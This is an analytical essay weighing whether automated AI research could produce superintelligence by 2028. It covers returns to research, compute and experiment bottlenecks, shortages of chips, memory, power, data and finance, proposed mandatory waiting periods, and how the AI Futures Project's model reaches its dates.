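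In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculated how fast the explosion would be if AI had taken over all research and neither chips nor data held it back. (The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.) With the average of the three estimates, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, and progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

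The estimates are very uncertain. Their 90% intervals run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last rules out a loop that fades. Counting authors also misses people in neighbouring fields whose work drives progress. More seriously, Chan and colleagues note that research effort and computing power grew together throughout the period. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates of *r* too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make them too low.

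The 17-month figure also depends on a surprisingly high value for *λ*, which measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research. The calculation treats *r* as the ratio *λ*/*β*, where *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The averages are 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*. A *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that models of this kind normally keep *λ* at or below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some work. If *λ* were 1 and *β* stayed at 1.01, *r* would be 0.99 and progress would not accelerate. If *λ* were 1 but *r* kept its average value, reaching a tenfold pace would take about 23 months instead of 17.

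Other estimates of *r* are no firmer, and its value could easily be above or below 1. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the resources devoted to improving them have both roughly tripled each year. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a detailed study of software in general, which found that returns may be high enough for an explosion but that the evidence is inconclusive. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson's later paper with Tom Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, models the process in more detail, but both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates, so their agreement adds little evidence.

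### Would experiments become the bottleneck?

Even an *r* well above 1 may not make progress accelerate if researchers run short of chips. Ryan Greenblatt's model of AI research gives labour a weight, *a*, of 0.55. Progress accelerates only if *r* × *a* exceeds 1, so *r* would have to exceed 1.8. With *a* at 0.55, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates put *r* × *a* between 0.66 and 1.05, so progress would slow over most of the range.

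Extra labour could also add less to progress as labour becomes plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that an AI model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one day. If expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's models, the company could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. These AI researchers would soon think of far more experiments than the company could run.

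Economists often describe such a shortage with the formula

speed of software progress = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*X*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*),

where *L* is labour, *X* is experiment compute and both start at 1. The number *ρ* measures how well one can replace the other. When *ρ* is below zero, labour is of little use without chips. If *X* stays at 1 and *L* grows without limit, *L*^*ρ* shrinks to nothing and the speed can never exceed 0.5^(1/*ρ*). *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* takes a *ρ* of −0.2 and finds that even an unlimited supply of godlike AIs would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

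METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled helps to test this. If better methods supplied two-thirds of past growth, as in Tadepalli's calculations, software progress must now be 2.5 times as fast as before. The table shows how much AI would have to speed up researchers to achieve that if experiment compute stayed on its old trend.

| *ρ* | Highest possible speed of software progress | Labour uplift needed for 2.5 times |
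|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 6.3 |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 7.7 |
| −0.4 | 5.7 times | 11 |
| −0.7 | 2.7 times | 66 |
| −1 | 2 times | impossible |

A doubling of overall progress is incompatible with a *ρ* of −1, and a *ρ* of −0.7 would require an absurdly large uplift. Davidson reaches the same conclusion without the formula. Labour has already sped up progress about twofold, which rules out the strong bottleneck views that some economists hold, but not a bottleneck that begins a little later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. With a *ρ* of −0.4, for example, nobody would have noticed a hard limit yet, but the pace of software progress could increase by only a little more than another factor of two.

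This argument assumes that the growth of experiment compute has not accelerated. Davidson says it hasn't, but Tadepalli thinks Anthropic's experiment compute has outgrown its old trend. If that compute is now twice what the old trend predicted, even a *ρ* of −1 is consistent with a doubling of overall progress, with a labour uplift of only 3.3. The strong bottleneck view is therefore weaker than it was, but it could regain support if Anthropic's experiment compute, which is unpublished, turns out to be well above the old trend.

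There is also a historical argument against severe bottlenecks. The ratio of researchers to computing power has changed by orders of magnitude. If each were nearly useless without the other, one of them should have become a hard limit at some point, but neither did. In the discussion under *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, its author found this argument "pretty compelling" and moved further towards a *ρ* above −0.2.

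The argument is weaker if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, because a company with a fixed number of chips can run fewer of these as its models grow. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour and chips substitute for each other by looking at how companies changed their mix of the two as relative prices changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive. Chan and colleagues read the same limited data as showing that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

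Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict what will work at full scale. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to very large ones, and better researchers might extend this to more kinds of results. But a training method can work well in a small test and fail at a thousand times the scale, and nobody has published enough data to show how often that happens.

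### Algorithms that need bigger computers

A method can also be unremarkable in small models but excellent in large ones, as with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, better pretraining algorithms made small models about 1.5 times as efficient each year, compared with 2.5 times for the largest ones. Some of what looks like progress in software may therefore depend on growing computing power.

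Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *A* and *T* are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising *A* to 1,000 changes nothing, because the computer is too small to benefit. If AI development were anything like this, an army of automated researchers could invent brilliant algorithms and have to wait years for the computers to use them.

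They also give a reason to doubt that it is. Companies have been buying more chips every year, so researchers have had little reason to look for methods that aren't suited to large computers. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would look for different methods, as university laboratories with small budgets already do, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

Davidson acknowledges that a twofold acceleration doesn't answer this objection, because training compute kept growing while it happened. The objection matters less for 2028, since AI companies plan to keep adding chips and their best algorithms will therefore not be held up by a lack of computers. If the objection is right, though, the pace of progress would depend on the supply of chips, and a company could not get ten years of progress in one year from software alone.

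### Is the present loop strong enough?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argued in September that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI, and expects progress that would be incredibly rapid for nearly any other technology. But ideas get harder to find, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. Cotra makes the same point about diminishing returns but reaches a far more dramatic conclusion.

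Naam's estimate refers to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which multiplies the strengths of the loop's stages together. Acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of software progress > 1.

The return to research is about 1. A unit of software progress is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, which has historically corresponded to about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For the speed-up to compound, each ECI point would therefore have to add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

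Cunningham and colleagues tested this by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out, there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it measures only labour, which is one part of research effort.

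By this calculation, the loop would have to be about 1.7 times stronger. It would be 5 to 10 times too weak only if research effort had grown by a factor of just 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 points. That growth is close to the uplift implied by what OpenAI's researchers would trade for the latest AI, but too small to double overall progress. METR's study, published about six weeks after Naam's essay, is therefore evidence against a gap of 5 to 10 times. It also undermines Naam's claim that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, since the pace has at least picked up.

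The 15% threshold is no more certain than the 9% figure. It holds only if the return to research is 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of that return range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would lower the threshold to between 13% and 8%, and the loop might already be strong enough.

The effect is probably getting stronger, too. Lifland and colleagues conclude that each ECI point must recently have been adding more to researchers' speed than the one before. Between April and October, the uplift that Anthropic's staff reported rose from 4x to 12x. If the best models gained about 10 points in those six months, as they would have at their average pace since August 2025, the uplift grew by about 12% per point. But this too is an increase in labour alone, and with Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 it would add only about 6% per point to research effort, so even these very high self-reports don't clearly meet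 the condition.

A METR experiment supports Naam's point about diminishing returns. Programmers compete to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as fast as possible, and METR had AI agents look for ways to cut the training time further. The agents found the first few improvements cheaply, but their progress had roughly levelled off by a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors need about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% cut in training time, but their returns diminish much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly strip the low branches but can't reach any higher.

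The agents' curve comes from a single run, and it shows what happens when a company spends more on the same model. In the feedback loop, the model itself gets better and may find efficiency gains that the earlier model couldn't. If it doesn't, running millions of copies would bring a short burst of progress that ends when the easy gains run out. Some parts of the work have clear limits however good the model is. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double its speed on that chip.

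### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra makes the boldest case for compounding. She writes that if the acceleration METR found causes further acceleration, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The simplest calculation that leads to such a date starts from the pace of progress at Anthropic, which doubled in the year to October 2026. Suppose each further doubling takes the same amount of progress. At twice the speed, the next doubling would take six months, the one after that three months, and so on, so the pace would become infinite by October 2027. Ord describes a similar calculation from 1985, in which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers speeding up the chips they ran on.

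This result depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling of the pace takes the same amount of progress. If each doubling instead took twice as much progress as the last, every doubling would take a year. By the end of 2028 the pace would be about 8.5 times the old one, and the 25 months from December 2026 would bring roughly nine years of progress at the old rate. That would be extraordinary, but the pace would never become infinite. We can't tell from one observed doubling which assumption is right.

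Lifland and colleagues report that a toy model of Davidson's also gives superintelligence in about a year if software alone can sustain an explosion. Davidson is much less sure that it can. He concluded from METR's study that AI is far better at research than he had realised, and he now expects full automation much sooner. But he raised his estimate of the chance of an explosion only moderately, because most of the new evidence concerns how much labour AI supplies. He writes that it "still could go either way" whether more labour leads to proportionally more progress.

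Davidson adds that sceptics can't dismiss the finding by crediting the speed-up to something other than AI. If AI supplied little of the extra labour, progress must have become easier, which would mean the returns to research are higher than people thought. This is a fair point about the past year, but it applies less to the next two if the improvement came from a one-off gain such as the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning.

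According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That counts against both Naam's view and the economists'. However, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, and one of its researchers told METR that compute was holding the work back. A limit that takes effect at three or four times the old pace would also be hard to detect at twice the old pace.

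The shortest time the loop can take to complete one cycle also limits progress. Ord calls this the generation time, and proves that progress can't become infinite by any date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Suppose the automated researchers in the explosive case, with *r* = 2 and *a* = 1, improved only once every three months. After 15 months, when the continuous version becomes infinite, the software would be about 15 times as good as at the start. After 24 months it would be about 4,700 times as good. The explosion still happens, but most of the improvement comes in the last six of those 24 months.

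Some loops are faster. An AI can rewrite the program that runs it as an agent within minutes, and a company can keep improving a finished model without training a new one. Ord doubts that the quickest loops would produce much progress on their own, because each covers only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. He thinks progress could plausibly speed up until the loop reached its maximum speed, continue at that high, steady rate for a while, and then level off.

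It is also unclear whether intelligence would explode or only the amount of research labour. In many of these models, doubling *S* means running twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. Ord calls that a labour explosion, since none of the researchers becomes more intelligent. Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. Real companies would use some of the labour to build more intelligent systems, so the models may understate what would happen. But Cunningham and colleagues think rapid gains are more likely in work that software can check, such as coding and mathematics, than across all cognitive tasks, as superintelligence would require.

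Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, thinks automated research would compress so much progress into one year that AI could match the best experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. If the pace of progress takes 17 months to rise tenfold, as Chan and colleagues calculate, a company would have to automate all its research by the end of July 2027 to reach that pace by the end of 2028. If the speed-up doesn't compound, even full automation today, at three times the old pace, would bring only about six years' worth of progress at the old rate by then.

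## Could shortages or a deliberate slowdown push the date past 2028?

Even a company that had automated all its research would need chips, electricity, data and money from outside. Most forecasts for the next two years assume these will keep arriving. For example, in *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) assumes computing power grows by about 180% a year whatever else happens, and considers this reasonable over about two years "absent a market crash".

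### Chips and data centres

The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch measures capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. Allowing for errors in its data, it puts the rate between 2.3 and 5.1. Over the 25 months to the end of 2028, the central rate would multiply capacity by about 12, and the low and high rates would multiply it by about 6 and 30.

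The sites now under construction won't deliver this growth evenly:

| Largest site | Date | Capacity in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | July 2026 | 1.1 million |
| Goodnight (Google) | October 2027 | 2.0 million |
| Cedar Rapids (QTS) | November 2027 | 3.5 million |
| Hyperion (Meta) | January 2028 | 3.7 million |

The record will therefore barely change for more than a year. Epoch expects it to return to the trend around the start of 2028, though the trend's central estimate would by then be about 5 million. Builders are also more likely to finish late than early.

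A company that can't get a bigger site can train for longer instead. Training compute for the leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate, partly because training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, after which it makes little economic sense to extend them. Without longer runs, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, so by the end of 2028 it would have grown 14-fold instead of 29-fold. That difference amounts to only about a month of progress at Anthropic's present pace, if training compute accounted for a third of past growth, as in Tadepalli's calculations.

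Leading companies can also grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. One company could therefore increase its computing power several times over even if world supply stood still, but the five combined could only somewhat more than double theirs, even if they took every AI chip in the world. At the recent rate, they would grow that much in roughly seven months.

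A shortage of chips will probably keep growth below the trend for much of 2027, but it is unlikely to stop growth before 2029. The evidence for this is mainly satellite images, permits and company announcements, which are more reliable for buildings than for the chips that will go into them.

### Memory and electricity

Every AI chip needs fast memory, and memory is scarce. Alderson, writing on a personal blog, notes that the price of one common type rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. Alderson blames most data-centre delays on shortages of memory, chips, power and construction workers, not on nervous investors. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC. AI companies could therefore roughly double their supply by outbidding the makers of phones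 and computers. After that they would need new factories, which take years to build. A 12-fold increase in the world's AI computing would need far more than twice the memory, unless chips used much less memory per unit of computing.

*3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of the chip analyst Dylan Patel's views, identifies memory and chip-making as the main limits by 2030. Memory could easily become a limit sooner, and it seems to be the physical shortage most likely to slow growth in total AI compute before 2029. The leading AI companies would be affected last, because they can pay the most.

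People have worried about electricity for longer. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) argued that energy and data would prevent a rapid intelligence explosion. It was responding to a forecast that the most advanced models would run on 10 gigawatts by 2028 and 100 gigawatts by 2030. A typical power plant supplies about one gigawatt. The essay objected mainly to the 100-gigawatt cluster, which a forecast of superintelligence by 2028 doesn't depend on.

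AI computing can grow faster than the energy supply because AI still uses a small share of all electricity and newer chips do more with each watt. According to a Stanford course page, energy is the current bottleneck because energy capacity grows by only 15% a year while demand for computing grows by 310%, but AI computing has already grown far faster than 15% a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest site's power capacity doubles every ten months and its computing capacity every seven, which implies that computing per watt has improved by roughly 40% a year.

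Patel thinks the US can add 20 gigawatts a year, partly from gas plants and restarted nuclear reactors, and expects no power crisis. But that may not be enough. AI already uses tens of gigawatts worldwide. If it uses 30, and that total grows as fast as power use at the largest site, AI will need another 39 gigawatts within a year and 90 more the year after. This is a rough estimate, since the world total may grow more slowly than the largest site's, but power shortages could well slow the industry as a whole by 2028. They are less likely to stop the leading companies, which already have sites with power. Construction times leave little room for surprises in either direction. The largest sites take just under two years to go from empty land to operation, so a project that starts after early 2027 will contribute little before 2029.

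### Text and practice tasks

Developers have already used most of the public text on the internet. A common rule of thumb is that the best amount of training text grows with the square root of training compute, so a run with 25 times the compute would need about five times as much text, which is more than people will write by 2028. Developers can partly make up for the shortfall by repeating good text, adding images and video, and training on model-generated solutions that a program has checked. Data for mathematics and code is unlikely to run out before 2029 because solutions in those fields are easy to check.

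Tasks that require judgement are harder to supply because someone has to find out whether the work was good. ronbodkin quotes the writer Tom Reed's argument that the data needed for superintelligence in most other fields will become available only once businesses throughout the economy use AI. Companies can't speed that up much by buying chips.

ronbodkin's model shows how much this could matter. It divides research taste into two skills. One is judging which small experiments will still work at full scale, which researchers can measure. The other is judging whether a better measurement means a more useful model, which often takes slow tests in the real world. If both improve by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI that matches top experts at nearly everything (TED-AI) arrives in June 2027. If the second improves by only 0.5, it arrives in February 2029. The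 figure of 0.5 is an assumption, so the 20-month delay is too. But no physical shortage considered here would plausibly cause such a long delay by itself, which makes feedback on judgement tasks the input most likely to push the date past 2028.

### Did reinforcement learning give a one-off boost?

Progress could also slow because, according to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, companies can't keep multiplying their spending on reinforcement learning once it takes up a large share of their computing budgets.

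Suppose a company spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning, and increases that amount 25-fold a year while its total training compute grows fivefold. The share rises to 5% after one year and 25% after two, and would have to exceed 100% after three. From then on, reinforcement learning compute can grow no faster than the total. If each fivefold increase in reinforcement learning compute lengthens horizons by the same proportion, progress would slow by half, for example from doubling every 3.5 months to doubling every seven. Companies don't publish these shares, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to the limit.

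Neither METR's doubling time nor the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has so far shown the slowdown that the essay predicted for 2026. The best Epoch score has risen faster than its trend since August 2025.

A reader of the essay noticed that growth in horizons at 80% success seemed to have returned to its earlier, slower rate after OpenAI's o3 model, from 2025. The best 80% horizon in February 2026 was about 90 minutes. The usual gap between 50% and 80% horizons suggests that the newest models' 80% horizons are between 2.5 and 6.5 hours. If so, the best 80% horizon has doubled every 4 to 12 months since February. That range includes both the fast and the slow trend, so this evidence for a slowdown is unresolved.

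The limit on reinforcement learning could also be real but hidden, if AI's help with research is making up for it. Progress would then depend more on that help than the steady trend suggests, and the limit could still push superintelligence past 2028.

### Can the companies pay?

Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in one quarter to $17 billion, but the company returned to an operating loss, according to Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026). Fortune put that loss at $567 million, or about 3% of revenue. The company had also promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing. That figure excludes another $150–175 billion of estimated payments for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

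A week later Anthropic raised the figure to $900.9 billion, but some payments are due as late as 2045, so the timing matters more for 2028 than the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the amount due at $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Four quarters of revenue at the latest level would come to $68 billion, so growth of less than 2% a quarter would cover the first year's commitments, though not salaries or anything else. From October 2027 the payments average about $117 billion a year, or 1.7 times that revenue. Anthropic would easily reach that level if it grew by 47% a quarter, but not if its growth stalled. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company's customers can leave at any time.

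Lenders have been willing to take that risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which profits from sales of those chips, promises to cover most of the loss on $30 billion if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the unprotected debt, which is repaid last. Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the next limit on growth.

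The sums still to come are much larger. Broadcom and its partners plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information, so the plan could require about $1 trillion. The Information argues that capital is already the main bottleneck.

The Bank of England is worried by the same guarantees that reassure Epoch. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose a customer and also have to pay Anthropic's lenders. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one place is increasingly likely to spread. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related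 bonds this year, over twice as much as last year, and puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion. The Bank expects the industry to need even more money in 2027.

None of this is a forecast of a crash. The week before the Bank's report, companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value, then recovered part of it, and no AI company stopped building as a result. If revenue keeps growing, money probably won't run out before 2029. But it could run out faster than any other input, because investors can change their minds in a week.

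### What would a fall in investment do?

A crash wouldn't remove the chips that companies already have. If Anthropic couldn't pay for its computing, someone else would probably use it, perhaps at a lower price. Many contracts would also stay in force through a bad year. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments carry conditions or termination rights, so the company can't easily get out of the remaining three-quarters or so. Google and Meta, which make large profits from other businesses, are behind three of the four sites in the table of record data centres, if Google is the user of Cedar Rapids.

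A crash would mainly cancel projects that builders haven't started, and few of those could open before 2029. The formula that reproduces Tadepalli's figures gives a rough idea of the worst case. Suppose Anthropic's progress is now twice the old pace and its computing power would normally grow 3.3-fold a year. If it got no new computing power for a year, it would lose about four months of progress, and if it got none for two years, it would lose about a year. If growth instead slowed to 1.8-fold a year for two years, it would lose about six and a half months. These estimates assume that AI's help with research stays constant, so the losses would be larger if that help would otherwise have grown.

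A crash in 2027 could therefore push a forecast of late 2028 into 2029, but it would have much less effect on a forecast of early 2028. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that investment depends on momentum and would be hard to restart, which matters more for the 2030s than for the next two years. The most likely cause of a crash is customers leaving because AI had stopped improving or couldn't do their work. In that case, superintelligence would probably have been further away than investors thought, even without the crash.

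### Deliberate slowing

Near-term forecasts usually assume that nobody slows development on purpose. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) states this assumption explicitly, giving dates "without any slowdown interventions". In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter does not cause a delay by itself, because the signatories asked for the means to slow development.

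Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has gone further. He called for slower progress in September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then proposed legislation that includes a mandatory wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies can use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait and is delaying a pretraining run by six weeks.

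Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate a similar delay for superintelligence. The delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The delay can still exceed the wait, because slower research also postpones the models that would have sped up later research. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

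| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait | 3.5–5 months to TED-AI (Lifland) |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 14-day wait | 4 weeks to TED-AI (Lifland), 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| One six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days (Lifland) |

Lifland's estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A law that took a year to pass would cause less delay. Even the full five-month delay would push superintelligence past 2028 only if it would otherwise have arrived in August 2028 or later.

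On most forecasts, a pause of a year or more would push superintelligence past 2028. Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A pause in the US alone would give Chinese companies time to catch up, though they would have far fewer chips. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

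## What dates do forecasters give, and how do they reach them?

The AI Futures Project's model produced both estimates of the effect of a mandatory wait, as well as the forecast that caused most of November's argument. Until then, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose dates were the group's earliest, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues all think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35–65%. METR's study of Anthropic did the most to change their minds, and it enters their model as a single number, 1.7.

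### Inside the model

The AI Futures Project's model simulates a leading AI company. The company has human researchers, chips for experiments and chips for training, and the supply of each follows a trend that the forecasters set. Its AI then feeds back into its research:

1. The more effective compute the company has (training compute adjusted for better software), the more coding tasks its AI can do and the better the AI's research taste.
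2. AI coders add to the work of the human ones, so the company gets through more experiments, as far as its chips allow.
3. Better taste lets the company learn more from each experiment.
4. The results make the software more efficient, though each gain takes more effort than the last. The next model has more effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

The forecasters give a range for each uncertain input, and a computer runs the simulation many times with values drawn from those ranges. The forecast is the spread of dates on which the simulated companies reach each milestone. In August they added to the simulation the time needed to train a new model with improved software, which made the fastest intelligence explosions less common.

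A simulated company has an Automated Coder once AI can do all its coding, and a SAR once the AI's research taste also matches that of the best people. After that, the AI's taste keeps improving beyond the human range, which speeds up research further. Lifland's central estimate is that the best researcher's taste is worth four times the median researcher's. If the best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, and every further 3 standard deviations also multiplies the value of taste by four, an AI 9 standard deviations above the median would be worth 4³, or 64, median researchers in this respect. No researcher that far above the median has been observed, so the figure rests entirely on the assumption that the same pattern continues beyond the human range.

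A rival model, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), leaves out this later phase and treats coding and taste as one skill. Its date of about 2032 is for automating AI research, not superintelligence. METR published it in February, nine months before its study of Anthropic.

### When would AI take over the coding?

The group's favourite way to date the Automated Coder starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is *U* now, has to reach *U*\* and its excess doubles every *d* months, the wait is

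*d* × log₂[(*U*\* − 1) / (*U* − 1)] months.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo used an uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. With these values, reaching the target takes 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, from August 2026, which gives a date of May 2028.

All three inputs are judgements rather than measurements. For present uplift, Kokotajlo weighed a METR study that found 1.04–1.2, an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4, and Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for research work as a whole. The formula gives September 2027 with an uplift of 4 and May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2. The staff surveys implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo chose 5, partly because Greenblatt and Lifland suspected it was longer. The target was set at 20, although the full model's median is 32.

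The group can also forecast from time horizons, but it then has to judge what horizon an Automated Coder needs. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. If horizons double every four months, as Kokotajlo then thought, that change alone brings the date forward by more than six months.

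Forecasters can also use revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn, then estimate when a leading company will earn that much. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) mentions a cruder version, which extends AI revenue until it makes up most of the world economy, and concedes that there is "something silly about this". Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter was equivalent to $68 billion a year. If that grew tenfold every year, it would pass half of the world's roughly $120 trillion economy in 2029. If it kept growing at the latest quarterly rate of 47%, it would do so around the start of 2031.

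In August, three members of the group used the same model with their own inputs and then adjusted the results for whatever they thought it left out. Their dates for an Automated Coder were far apart:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

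The medians differ by 26 months, which is longer than the time left before the end of 2028. Lifland had moved the date later to allow for mistakes in the model and data shortages. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too high and lowered it to 60%. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because uplift, time horizons and revenue all gave nearly the same date, but the same person had guessed the inputs to all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that the forecasters may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

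### Where does 1.7 come from?

METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Splitting a doubling in that proportion, so that the parts multiply back to 2, gives

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 for AI and 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 for everything else.

Rounded, AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. (Taking 80% of the extra speed instead gives 1.8, which is close enough not to matter.)

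The uncertainty in METR's inputs affects the result much more. The same calculation gives 1.2 with METR's low figure for the overall speed-up (1.3) and 2.4 with its high figure (3). Tadepalli attributes only 44% of the acceleration to AI's help with labour, which would lower the result to 2^0.44, or 1.36.

Lifland and colleagues left their model and its input ranges unchanged and discarded every simulated future that didn't match a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026. Half of the remaining futures have a SAR by February 2027. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the group also used the model to roughly reproduce the course of its scenario *AI 2027*, in which the speed-up doesn't reach 1.7 until about April 2027. If the 1.7 estimate for November 2026 is right, the speed-up is about five months ahead of that scenario.

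Very few futures passed the filter. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive, the August model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Either something unlikely had happened or the model was wrong. Suppose someone had been 90% sure of the model in August, and thought such a speed-up had a 40% chance if the model was wrong. The probability that the model was right and the speed-up happened is then 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036, and the probability that the model was wrong and the speed-up happened is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. They should now think it slightly more likely than not that the model is wrong. Filtering gives good dates only if the model's structure is sound and the error was in its inputs. The group looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

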